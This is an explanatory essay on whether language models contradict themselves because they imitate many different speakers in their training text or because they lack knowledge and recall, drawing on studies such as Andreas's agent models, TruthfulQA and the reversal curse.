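# Do language models contradict themselves because they imitate many speakers?

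## What a model's contradictions are and why their cause matters

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people now look up facts with them, much as they would in a reference book. But a model can give opposite answers to the same question, depending on what else is in the conversation.

Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, clearly contradicted itself in an experiment by Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), reported in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They asked the model a set of yes/no questions about chakras, the energy centres of Indian spiritual tradition, in an otherwise empty chat, and it got about 78% of them right. They then asked the same questions after a script, drafted by another language model, in which the chatbot explains the spiritual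 power of chakras at length and ends up describing itself as a god. This time Gemma got every question wrong, so it had reversed every answer it previously got right. Its answers on general science hardly changed, so the script had not simply made it worse at answering questions in general.

The clashing answers came from separate prompts, one with the script and one without, so this is an across-context contradiction. A within-context contradiction occurs within a single document or conversation. *The Persona Selection Model*, by Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of the AI company Anthropic, gives an example from the company's own Claude Haiku 4.5. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, the model first called the sum incorrect, then called it correct, apologised for the confusion and settled on true. The distinction matters because models learn from web text, where people contradict each other far more often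 than they contradict themselves within a page. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, pointed out that this text is incoherent as a whole, but that individual documents are mostly coherent.

Two answers can differ without contradicting each other. *Discrepancy Detection at the Data Level* (2025), a work on multilingual question answering, counts a pair of answers as a contradiction only when one explicitly denies what the other asserts. It puts answers that could both be true in different places or traditions in a separate category. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models in twelve languages who invented the radio. A Russian answer that mentions Alexander Popov does not contradict an English one that mentions Guglielmo Marconi, as long as both call the credit disputed.

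It is less clear whether a refusal can contradict an answer. In a case from *Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a model correctly names the Danube as the river that flows through the Iron Gate gorge, but declines to answer when the prompt also describes the user as an orthodontist. In the second reply, the model takes on the orthodontist's identity and says its knowledge covers only dentistry. The two replies contradict each other in a sense, but about what the model knows rather than about the river.

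### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next:

p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats. This loop, called next-token prediction, produces answers of any length.

Because the draw is random, one prompt can yield different answers on different runs. Suppose a model puts 70% on "Yes" and 30% on "No". Two runs of the identical prompt will then disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%, through sampling variation alone. A single pair of conflicting answers from two contexts is therefore weak evidence that the probabilities changed between them. Researchers can estimate the probabilities by repeating prompts (Guey and colleagues sent every prompt to each model five times) or read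 them directly from the model. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) uses direct readings to compare the probabilities that a model put on "Yes" and "No" after conversations with different users.

Turning off the randomness does not fully solve the problem. With the temperature setting at zero, the program always picks the most probable token, so a drop in an answer's probability from 51% to 49% flips the output even though the probabilities have barely changed.

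Sampling also affects context, because each token drawn becomes part of the context for the next. Andreas imagines a text that is about to present the best evidence for some claim about rutabagas, and the next word drawn happens to be "sentient". From then on, a good predictor has to predict what else a person who believes root vegetables are sentient would write, so a chance draw has determined what kind of author it is predicting.

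The probabilities come from training. In the first phase, pre-training, developers show the network an enormous body of text (books, news, code, forum threads) and adjust it until it predicts each next token well. The result is a base model. Predicting well takes more than grammar. The network needs a method for multiplication to continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, as Marks and colleagues note, and it needs some model of Barack Obama to continue one of his speeches. A speaker is any such source of text with its own beliefs and manner, whether a real author, a type of author or a character in a novel. A cue is anything in the prompt that gives evidence about who is writing, who is asking or whom the text addresses.

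A base model continues documents, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Developers can turn it into a rough chatbot by formatting the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and having the network write the Assistant's lines. Post-training then adjusts the network, using demonstrations, preferences or rewards, to make those lines more helpful and accurate. The Assistant is the character whose replies a post-trained model produces by default. It is distinct from the network, which can still write lines for other characters, such as a pirate, when prompted.

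### What "belief" can mean for a language model

It is useful to say that Gemma believed one thing about chakras and then another, provided that "believed" refers to something measurable. Here, a model believes a claim if it is disposed to assert it, defend it and reason from it, or if it represents the claim internally as true. This doesn't imply that the model is conscious. Philosophers held versions of this view long before chatbots. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) cites Stalnaker's 1984 definition, which says that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true.

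Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turn the idea into a test. They describe a case to a model, for instance a patient who may have chronic kidney disease, and ask for 16 different responses to it. Some prompts ask how probable the disease is, others whether to order a test or take a bet at given odds. They then try to account for all the replies with one hidden number z between 0 and 1, the degree of belief. For a yes/no decision the chance of a yes follows

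logit Pr(yes | z) = α + β · logit(z), with β > 0

where logit(z) is log(z / (1 − z)), α sets how readily the model says yes and β how sharply its decision depends on the belief. If a z inferred from some replies predicts the others, the model behaves as though it had a belief on the matter. If no single number will do, the word is not earning its keep.

A truth probe instead uses the network's internal activations, the long list of numbers that each layer produces as it processes text. Lampinen and colleagues built their probe from general yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. They gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the activations at that last word. Then they fitted a logistic regression, a simple classifier that learns a weight for each number so that the weighted sum is high for true answers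 and low for false ones. They held back a tenth of the questions to test it. For a new question, the margin is the probe's score for the true answer minus its score for the false one. A positive margin suggests that the network represents the true answer as the truer one, and a negative margin suggests the reverse.

The classifier's result is only suggestive, because the classifier, or probe, learns whatever separated its training examples. In a chatbot, true answers are also the answers that post-training rewarded, so a probe might detect the expected reply rather than the true one. To distinguish the two, Lampinen and colleagues added training examples in which the user declares an opposite day and wants every answer reversed. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, raise a more general worry: even if models have degrees of confidence,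 researchers' techniques may not measure them accurately. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four criteria that an internal representation must meet to count as a belief, and allows that models may contain nothing that meets them.

It can also be unclear whose belief a measurement captures. Smolin and Wilder distinguish a model, which is one fixed set of weights, from an instance, which is that model together with a particular text in front of it. If a model learned from people with incompatible beliefs, Andreas sees no reason to expect the model as a whole to have a belief about any given proposition. In his view, there are only the beliefs of the individual speakers it is modelling in context. A disposition measured in one conversation should therefore be treated as a fact about that conversation until measurements in other contexts show that it holds for the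 model.

### Two explanations

According to the mixture-of-speakers account, a model contradicts itself mainly because it imitates different speakers in different contexts. The people who wrote the training text disagree with one another, and a model that has learned to predict them reproduces their disagreements when the cues change.

According to the capability-deficit account, models contradict themselves mainly because they lack knowledge, fail to recall it or compute incorrectly. On this view, a model that had learned a fact properly and could recall it reliably would give the same answer however it was asked, and different prompts only expose different gaps.

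Marks and colleagues offer a comparison with fiction. When a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C, the author may know better and want the character to be wrong, or may believe it too. The sentence on the page is the same either way. Gemma's answers on chakras could also be explained in two ways. The script may have led the model to answer as a mystic would. Or Gemma's knowledge of the subject may have been weak to begin with (it missed more than a fifth of the questions in the empty chat), and a long, confident script was enough to override it.

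Whether post-training leaves a model with one speaker is a separate question. It may make the model speak reliably as the Assistant, or the right cue may still bring out the other speakers. Someone could therefore accept the mixture account for base models and still expect a well-trained chatbot to be consistent. It is also possible that the Assistant is the only speaker left and contradicts itself because it makes mistakes.

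### Why the cause matters

If contradictions are errors, they should disappear as models improve. A factual question has only one right answer, and more knowledge, better recall and longer computation all make a model more likely to give it. Two incompatible answers also cannot both be true, so each contradiction is evidence of a mistake, and engineers can look for its cause.

If contradictions are faithful imitation, neither of these things follows, because of how pre-training scores a model. The score is based on the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and it is best when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text in each context. Suppose that a corpus holds equal amounts of text from medical textbooks and healers' newsletters, and that 95% of the textbook passages on chakras deny that they exist while 5% of the newsletter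 passages do. A perfect predictor will put 95% on denial in the first setting and 5% in the second. Its answers across the two settings will clash about 90% of the time, and further training on the same text will not change that. A cruder model that could not tell the two styles apart would put 50% on denial in both, so it would imitate the text less well but contradict itself only half the time, entirely because of random sampling.

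One of the contradictory answers is still false, but that isn't evidence that the model lacked the correct information. *Are language models rational?* (2024) treats truth as the standard of correctness for belief, so a false belief is defective. Imitation is judged by likeness to the original, so a false sentence can be a flawless imitation of someone who is mistaken.

The remedy also depends on the cause. Better training data, a search tool or more computation can help a model that contradicts itself because it lacks a fact. If the model is instead imitating a crank well, the prompt or post-training has to bring out a different speaker, because a model with more facts might imitate the crank just as well or better. The cause also matters to anyone who uses consistency checks, which look for contradictions among a model's answers without requiring a known correct answer.

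Contradictions need not all have the same cause, and some may have both causes at once. Marks and colleagues suggest both for the 3 + 5 reply. They suspect that the network models the Assistant as someone who answers "No" to simple yes/no sums, perhaps because such questions look like tricks, and also as someone helpful and knowledgeable. They also suspect that the network lacks the ability to combine the two into one believable character.

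## The case that contradictions come from imitating many speakers

The mixture-of-speakers account assumes that a network can learn several conflicting speakers from one body of text and keep them apart. The clearest evidence that networks can do this comes from an experiment with an artificial encyclopedia.

### An encyclopedia whose authors disagree

Andreas set up a toy world made of short statements, such as "cats are mammals" and "elephants are not small". Authors of type A believe one set of these statements, and authors of type B believe a different set. Type O authors believe everything in both sets, including the statements that conflict. The three types contribute equally to an encyclopedia. Each article has one author and lists things that author believes.

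He generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small recurrent network on them. A recurrent network reads text in order and keeps a running summary of it, called the hidden state. In this network, the hidden state was a list of 512 numbers. Nothing in the articles identified their authors.

Andreas then had the network write its own articles. Of these, 31% fitted a type A author, 33% fitted a type B author and the other 36% fitted only a type O author. These shares are close to the one-third shares in the encyclopedia. Two of the network's articles drawn at random would be one of type A and one of type B about a fifth of the time (2 × 0.31 × 0.33).

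Within an article, though, the network kept to one author. A linear classifier that read the hidden state at the fifth token identified the author's type 98% of the time on unseen articles. That shows only that the hidden state contained the information, so Andreas also tested whether it affected the output. When he started the network from the average hidden state for type A articles, it produced type A statements 89% of the time and type O statements the rest of the time. The information about the author in the hidden state therefore influenced what the network wrote.

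A network that always wrote as a type A author would contradict itself much less, but it would be a worse model of the encyclopedia. Type O authors hold conflicting beliefs, so an article that contradicts itself from one line to the next can also be an accurate imitation. The account therefore covers contradictions within a single context as well as across contexts.

Andreas concludes that the network as a whole has no coherent view of the toy world. For the same reason, he denies that a real language model as a whole holds beliefs. He says this in a footnote about earlier research that ascribed beliefs to whole models and tried to make them consistent. On this view, someone who complains that the model contradicts itself is wrong to expect the whole model to be consistent.

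Andreas acknowledges that real authors do not write random lists of facts. In his fuller picture, an author has beliefs and desires, forms an intention to communicate something, and writes text to carry it out. Two speakers with the same beliefs can therefore give different answers if one wants to inform and the other wants to amuse.

Product reviews come closer to this than the encyclopedia does, since they are short and mostly coherent individually but contradict one another. Andreas recounts a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. One number in the network's hidden state predicted with 92% accuracy whether a rating was positive or negative. When the researchers fixed that number at its highest or lowest value, the network wrote glowing or scathing reviews.

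Unlike those two experiments, a smaller demonstration shows a model giving a wrong answer while it has the right one available. Andreas prompted a version of GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, with a story in which Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the story described Pat as a physicist, the model had Pat predict that the two would fall at the same rate. When the story described Pat as someone who had never seen the demonstration, the model had Pat predict that the bowling ball would hit the ground first, then added that this was incorrect and explained why. The model's ignorance of physics does not explain why Pat's two predictions contradict each other.

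The same version of GPT-3 also produced contradictions that no sensible author would write. Given the sentence "I never ate grilled cheese before my mother died", it generated a continuation in which the mother had always made grilled cheese for the narrator in childhood. Andreas treats this as a failure to keep track of the author, and he grants that real models infer their authors much less cleanly than his toy network did. So even an advocate of the account does not attribute all contradictions within a single context to imitating many speakers.

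### Simulators and roles

*Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, generalises the idea with a comparison to physics. Students obey the laws of physics whether they pass or fail an exam, but the exam tests the students' knowledge, not the laws of physics. Janus similarly separates the network (the simulator) from the characters and processes that appear in its text (the simulacra), and holds that many judgements about what a model can do are really judgements about one simulacrum.

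The essay's central claim is the prediction orthogonality thesis, which holds that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goals and any degree of skill, up to the limit of the model's own power. A stronger model can portray stronger reasoners, but it can also portray weak ones, and it should do so more accurately than a weak model could. If a prompt makes a muddled speaker likely, a more capable model will produce a more lifelike imitation of that speaker's confusion, so better models need not contradict themselves less.

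The thesis describes an ideal, and janus qualifies it. It applies to a real network only if the network has acquired the goal of prediction it was trained for, which researchers cannot assume. The training text is also only a sample, so several different rules might predict it equally well but give different predictions for a prompt unlike anything in it. Most prompts that produce coherent text are like this, so researchers have to test how a network imitates a speaker in a new situation.

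Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a similar view in terms of acting. A chatbot plays the part that its prompt describes, and the conversation keeps revising the part. They think improvised theatre is the better comparison, because the model maintains a distribution over all the characters that fit the text so far instead of settling on one beforehand. Each new line rules out some of those characters.

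Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it yes/no questions, then gives up and asks what the object was. The chatbot names something that fits all its answers. If the person regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. A player who had picked an object at the start could not do this. The chatbot had only a set of objects that its answers had not yet ruled out, and in their view it holds its character in the same way.

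Two runs can contradict each other even when no two people in the training text disagree on the question. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe the same effect in simulated survey subjects. A prompt that specifies a person by a few demographic traits fits many people, so two independent runs may fill in the remaining traits differently and produce conflicting results. They write that this is "not a model error", because the experimenter has sampled two different people who both match the description. Their remedy is to add each newly generated trait to the prompt before asking anything else, or to start from a long life story that few people could share.

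Shanahan and colleagues also use repeated sampling to work out why a model gave a false answer. If the model is making something up, its replies to the same prompt will vary widely in meaning. If it is playing an honest character and its weights hold wrong information, it will keep giving the same wrong reply. Their example is a model that names France as World Cup champion because its training ended before Argentina won in 2022. They describe it as playing a knowledgeable person from 2018. But the error seems to come from a gap in the model's knowledge more than from the character, since the model has no 2022 result to give and would probably name France in any sensible role.

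A single speaker can also contradict himself across conversations on purpose, by lying. Suppose a base model plays a dishonest car dealer with two customers. One knows the car's mileage but not its age, and the other knows its age but not its mileage. The dealer lies to each about whatever that customer doesn't know. His story may stay consistent within each conversation, but comparing the two exposes the lies. A contradiction between two conversations therefore doesn't by itself show that the speaker has changed.

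Shanahan and colleagues confine their argument to base models and call the effect of further training on it unclear.

### What a perfect predictor would do

In the example of the medical textbooks and the healers' newsletters, the prompt made clear which kind of text a perfect predictor was continuing. Prompts usually leave this uncertain, and a little probability theory covers the general case.

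Suppose that several speakers s could have written a given context. The probability of an answer is then a weighted average over them:

p(answer | context) = Σₛ p(s | context) × p(answer | s, context)

The first factor is the probability that s is the writer, given the context. The second is the probability that s would give this answer in that context. Kang and colleagues use an integral instead of a sum because they define a speaker as a person in a particular state of emotion, belief and purpose, and such states vary continuously.

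Cues work through the first factor. By Bayes' rule,

p(s | context) ∝ p(s) × p(context | s)

so a phrase that one group of writers uses far more often than another moves weight towards the first group, even if it has nothing to do with the question. The second factor also includes the context, which leaves room for someone like the car dealer, who adjusts his answer to his audience.

Training pushes a network towards this average. Write p for the true probabilities in the text and q for the network's. The network's expected loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

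E[−log q(answer | context)] = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

H(p) measures how unpredictable the text itself is, and no network can lower it. KL(p ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the network's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative and is zero only when the two match in every context. The best possible predictor therefore reproduces the weighted average exactly, including the disagreements. It doesn't need to contain anything like a list of speakers to do this.

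An invented example shows how this leads to contradictions. Suppose that 70% of the people who write about some yes/no question answer "no" with probability 0.95, and the other 30% answer "no" with probability 0.10. If nothing in the prompt indicates which group is writing, a perfect predictor gives

p(no) = 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.695

Now add a cue, perhaps a turn of phrase, that is nine times as likely to come from the smaller group. The weights change from 0.70 and 0.30 to 0.70 and 2.70, which after rescaling to sum to one are about 0.206 and 0.794. The probability becomes

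p(no) = 0.206 × 0.95 + 0.794 × 0.10 ≈ 0.275

The most probable answer has switched from "no" to "yes".

A weaker imitator might underrate the cue, treating it as only twice as likely to come from the smaller group. Its weights are then about 0.538 and 0.462, and its probability of "no" is 0.558. It still answers "no", so it does not contradict itself. In this example, the answer switches when the model treats the cue as more than about 2.6 times as likely to come from the smaller group. A model that steadily improved at using cues would show no contradiction until it passed that threshold, and then suddenly show one.

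Those figures assume that the program always picks the most probable answer. If it samples instead, the weaker imitator also contradicts itself, though less often than the perfect predictor. A run without the cue and a run with it disagree about 48% of the time for the weaker imitator and about 59% for the perfect predictor. Two runs without the cue already disagree 42% of the time for either one, so even reading the cue perfectly adds only about 17 percentage points, less than the switch from "no" to "yes" might suggest.

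The example proves that a model can predict perfectly and still contradict itself, and that better prediction can increase contradiction, but not that contradictions in real models arise this way. The increase also depends on the particular error given to the weaker imitator. A model that overestimated the cue, treating it as twenty-seven times as likely to come from the smaller group, would predict worse than the perfect model and contradict itself more. And an observer who sees only the outputs can't tell whether a switch from 0.695 to 0.275 means that a model has correctly inferred a new speaker or that it lacks a firm answer and follows whatever the prompt suggests.

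However, the formula limits where such contradictions can occur. If both groups answer "no" with probability 0.95, no cue about which group is writing changes the total probability of "no". Contradictions from imitation should therefore cluster on questions that divide writers. They should be rare on questions where writers agree, such as whether 3 + 5 = 8, so contradictions there need some further explanation.

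How close real base models come to the ideal also matters. Kang and colleagues tested seven open base models of 7 to 24 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on five collections of dialogue, including Reddit threads and chatbot logs. If a model has matched the distribution of human replies, it should assign real human replies about the same probability as its own. The two probabilities were nearly equal for the base models but far apart for their chatbot versions, a sign of how much post-training changes the mixture. Near-equality is necessary for a match but doesn't prove one, because a model could be right about how varied people's replies are and wrong about their content. Kang and colleagues also report that base models sometimes drift away from the kind of dialogue they are continuing, and may lose track of a speaker's state of mind over long contexts.

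### Larger models that repeated more misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) gave an early sign that better imitation could make answers worse. It contains 817 questions, on subjects such as health, law and superstition, that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The paper distinguishes two sources of false answers. A model may have failed to learn something from its training text, as GPT-3 had failed to learn multiplication when it gave 14812 as the product of 1241 and 123 (it is 152,643). A model may also repeat a falsehood because it learned the text very well, which could be why it says that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Lin and colleagues use the term "imitative falsehoods" for false answers that are probable in the training text, and they predicted that larger models would produce more of them.

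The largest GPT-3 model gave the fewest true answers. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version answered "You smash a mirror", while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. People judged whether each answer was true and whether it gave any relevant information. "No comment" counted as true but uninformative.

| GPT-3 version | True | Informative | Both |
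|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| 175 billion, "helpful" prompt | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |
| 175 billion, "harmful" prompt | 12.5% | 97.7% | 10.9% |

The last column makes the trend less striking, because the largest model gave slightly more answers that were both true and informative than the smallest did. It also gave fewer empty answers, like the one about the mirror, and mostly gave false ones instead. We would still expect this if the account is right, since a small model that cannot produce a relevant sentence cannot repeat a superstition either. But it doesn't show that larger models replaced correct information with errors. A multiple-choice version of the test gives firmer support, because models could not score by rambling and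 the larger ones still did worse.

The way Lin and colleagues wrote the questions could also have created the trend. For 437 of the questions, they tried drafts on the largest GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently got right, which handicaps that model. They wrote the other 380 without this check. The average truth score on these still fell with size, from 0.378 for the smallest GPT-3 to 0.284 for the largest, though the 6.7-billion-parameter version did worst. GPT-Neo and GPT-J, a separate family of models that wasn't used to select questions, showed a similar decline.

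Lin and colleagues then tested whether odd wording was causing the larger models' errors. They changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia of the same form, and larger models answered these questions more truthfully. Paraphrasing the original questions changed the scores little. The researchers concede that weaknesses related to meaning rather than wording are harder to rule out.

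The last two rows of the table are the most relevant to contradictions because the same model answers the same questions in both. The "helpful" prompt presented the answers as the careful work of a Professor Smith, and the "harmful" one contained conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. Neither included any information about the test questions. Andreas takes the results as evidence that models can distinguish true answers from false ones and are more likely to give the true ones when the author seems to want to inform. Later experiments on a "truthful persona" test this idea directly.

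The table supports him only in part. With the helpful prompt, the share of true answers rose by almost 38 percentage points, but the share that were both true and informative rose by only about three, so most of the additional true answers offered no relevant information. The harmful prompt, a passage of conspiracy theory unrelated to the questions, is better evidence. Answers stayed as informative as before, but the share that were both true and informative dropped from 18.2% to 10.9%. The passage caused this change, not random sampling, because the model always chose the most probable token.

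Later models reversed the trend with size. Lin and colleagues report that four newer systems all did better than the original GPT-3: InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on human preferences; WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 with a text browser and a search engine; Gopher, whose developers filtered its training text more heavily for high-quality and scientific sources; and a model from Anthropic. On the multiple-choice test, the larger versions of InstructGPT, Gopher and the Anthropic model began to improve with size, though slowly. A straight-line extrapolation put an InstructGPT with 10²⁰ parameters at 48%, against 95% for people, although Lin and colleagues expected faster progress.

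The reversal narrows the claim about scale but doesn't refute the imitation account. Anthropic had used context distillation, which trains a model to behave as though a particular prompt were always present. The prompt here encouraged helpful, honest and harmless answers. Without that step, Anthropic's model showed the same decline with size as GPT-3. Preference training and filtered text plausibly also work by changing whom the model imitates. But the best performer of the four was WebGPT, which could look things up, and this suggests that models also give wrong answers because they lack information.

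### Honest reviewers of films that do not exist

A critic can accept all of this and still object that models predict text and do not simulate people. If asked to review a nonexistent film in the voice of a character famous for honesty, such as Spock from *Star Trek*, ChatGPT may well produce a confident review. The critic argues that an honest person would admit to never having heard of the film, so a model that was simulating Spock would have him admit this too.

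Prediction easily explains the result. People who haven't seen a film rarely post about it, even to say they haven't seen it. People also rarely ask for reviews of films that don't exist, so in the training text, a request for a review is followed by a review.

Part of the objection targets the idea that the network contains miniature people, which the account does not need. The formula for the perfect predictor does not refer to them, and Shanahan and colleagues explicitly take no position on whether a model represents its characters internally. The simulation, as janus uses the term, is the text as it unfolds, one sampled token after another. A model can match the probabilities without reproducing Spock's thoughts.

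The best reply to the rest is that a speaker is a person in a situation, and the model infers both. Suppose that 99% of people have not seen a certain film and one in 100,000 of them posts to say so, while one in 20 of those who have seen it posts a review. About 98% of the posts will then come from people who saw the film. A cue for honesty makes the model more likely to imitate honest reviewers, and nearly all the honest reviewers in the training text are describing films they have watched. When asked about a film that doesn't exist, the model therefore imitates an honest person who has seen it and writes a sincere-sounding review.

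This reply lets us match almost any output to some speaker after the fact, if necessary by supposing a Spock who lives in a world where the film was made. An account that can always do this explains nothing unless we specify beforehand which speakers are common in a given kind of text. We can do that here, because people do say "I haven't seen it" in two-way conversation. A base model should therefore admit ignorance more often when the prompt looks like a chat between friends than when it looks like a page of reviews. An anecdote offers some support for this approach. A user who couldn't get ChatGPT to make up details about one imaginary website succeeded by asking it to compare two of them, perhaps because written comparisons nearly always concern sites that exist.

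Even so, the mixture account explains only part of the problem. Repeating the request for a review several times will probably produce different plots, with the hero dying in one version and marrying in another. The account explains why every version sounds as if the writer has seen the film, but the plots differ because the model has no facts about the film to constrain them.

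## The case that contradictions are failures of capability

According to the capability-deficit account, models contradict themselves about real things for much the same reason that ChatGPT invents film plots, which is that they lack the knowledge they need or can't use it. The best argument for this account is that many of the contradictions are unlike anything a human speaker would say. Someone who can name Tom Cruise's mother can usually name her famous son too, and someone who has just checked that 3 + 5 is 8 doesn't then deny it.

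A contradiction that worsens a model's pre-training score, which measures how well it predicts text, is stronger evidence of a failure of capability than one that merely resembles no human speaker, since people can be strange. When writers disagree about a question, a model can score better by contradicting itself. But when nearly all of them give the same answer, a model that sometimes gives a different one is putting probability on text that almost nobody writes, and its score gets worse. Such a contradiction is a failure of imitation as well as a false statement, so a better predictor should produce fewer of them.

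### A fact recalled under one wording but not another

A model can store a fact and still fail to produce it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage, cut off just before the key name, and had it finish the sentence or answer a question about the fact. They counted the fact as stored if the model was right more than half the time. They then asked four different questions about the fact without the passage, and counted it as known only if the model passed on all four.

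The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them when they had to answer without reasoning first. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that the model had not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. As the models grew, the share that they had stored but could not recall without reasoning rose as high as 40%.

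Learning can create contradictions before it removes them, so more knowledge doesn't always make a model more consistent. A model that has never learned a fact may fail on every version of a question about it, while a model that has partly learned the fact will succeed on some versions and fail on others.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, measured how often rewording a question changes the result. GPT-4.1-mini wrote several paraphrases of each question, and automatic checks removed those that changed its meaning. The researchers turned off random sampling, so any change had to come from the wording. The mismatch rate is the percentage of questions for which the result on the original wording differs from the most common result across the paraphrases. These are the rates for six sizes of Qwen3, an open model family from the Chinese company Alibaba:

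| Qwen3 parameters | SimpleQA (obscure facts) | TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH-500 (harder maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 9.1% | 21.9% | 17.7% | 23.3% |
| 1.7 billion | 21.8% | 23.1% | 11.4% | 11.9% |
| 4 billion | 20.3% | 19.0% | 5.7% | 7.3% |
| 8 billion | 16.3% | 15.7% | 4.8% | 8.4% |
| 14 billion | 16.3% | 11.7% | 3.3% | 5.6% |
| 32 billion | 15.0% | 13.7% | 4.1% | 6.2% |

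On the two maths tests, the largest model's mismatch rate is about three-quarters lower than the smallest's, as the capability-deficit account predicts. On TruthfulQA it is only a little over a third lower. The mixture account could explain the difference, since writers disagree about superstitions far more than about arithmetic. Some of the paraphrases also varied in tone, which might act as a cue. But the largest model answered only 65% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly, compared with 94% on GSM8K, so it may just have learned less about the subjects in TruthfulQA.

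The SimpleQA column is a poor measure of contradiction. The researchers graded factual answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model got only about 1% of the questions right. Over 90% of its mismatches must therefore be between a wrong answer and no answer, which don't contradict each other. The smallest model's low mismatch rate doesn't show that it is reliable, since it got no questions right.

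*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found a related pattern across many models. Among those with up to 15 billion parameters, the more accurate models tended to be less consistent when questions were paraphrased (a correlation of −0.51). Among larger models, the more accurate ones tended to be more consistent (0.79). We would expect this if weak models fail consistently, middling ones recall facts unreliably and strong ones recall them reliably.

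Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of phrasing in 104 statistical tests, but they compared overall distributions of scores. Although Faghih and colleagues found that rewording changed which questions a model answered correctly, the losses and gains roughly balanced, so overall accuracy usually changed by no more than five percentage points. Both results could be true of a model whose recall is unreliable but which doesn't find either style of question easier in general.

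Faghih and colleagues go further and treat a correct answer to even one paraphrase as a sign that the model knows the fact, but some of those answers could be lucky guesses. When the researchers had GPT-3.5 paraphrase SimpleQA questions before answering, its correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its incorrect answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. Most of the change came from the model attempting questions it had previously left unanswered.

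### A fact learned in one direction only

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Tom Cruise as her son. When asked for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, it could name a parent 79% of the time. Given the parent's name, it identified the celebrity child only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. The model contradicts itself if it names somebody else as Pfeiffer's son or denies that she has a famous son, but not if it merely fails to name him.

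To rule out differences in what GPT-4 had read, the researchers invented facts, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*", and taught them to GPT-3 by fine-tuning, which means further training on a small set of examples. Some of the facts always put the name first, and others always put the description first. For description-first facts, the largest GPT-3 gave the right name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the right description from the name only 0.1% of the time. For name-first facts, it scored 50% when giving the description from the name and zero in reverse.

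Next-token prediction may explain these failures. Training on "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" adjusts the network to produce her name after his, but not his after hers. The network can still do the reasoning, since GPT-4 easily reverses such a statement when it appears in the prompt. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) supports this explanation with controlled experiments that trace the failures to word order and rule out a failure to understand inverse relations such as "mother of" and "child of".

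Berglund and colleagues raise one way that imitation could explain the curse instead. Language models learn to predict what people write, so a model might have worked out the reversed fact without having any reason to write it. The paper's probability measurements make this unlikely. After reading a description, the fine-tuned models gave the correct name no more probability than a random name from the same set. If the models had worked out the reversed fact, we would expect at least a small increase, since one of the possible writers would be someone who knew the answer.

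Post-training may have taught GPT-4's Assistant character to avoid discussing private individuals, which might also have affected its answers. But the Llama-1 base models, which had no such training, showed the same gap. A person who writes "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is" will very probably continue with "Tom Cruise", so a model that doesn't is predicting what people write badly.

Newer models have a smaller gap, at least on better-documented facts. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Reasoning before answering narrowed this gap from nine points to two. With multiple-choice options, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models they tested, which suggests that the models had learned the association but had trouble retrieving it.

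Training on both orders also nearly closes the gap, according to *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*. But the model may still store the two directions separately, rather than as a single fact it can use either way. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found signs of such separate storage in networks trained with methods that reduce the reversal curse. If large models improve in the same way, they should still make reversal errors on rare facts that their training text gives in only one order. Facts can also fail to carry over from one language to another.

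### Knowledge that a model does not apply

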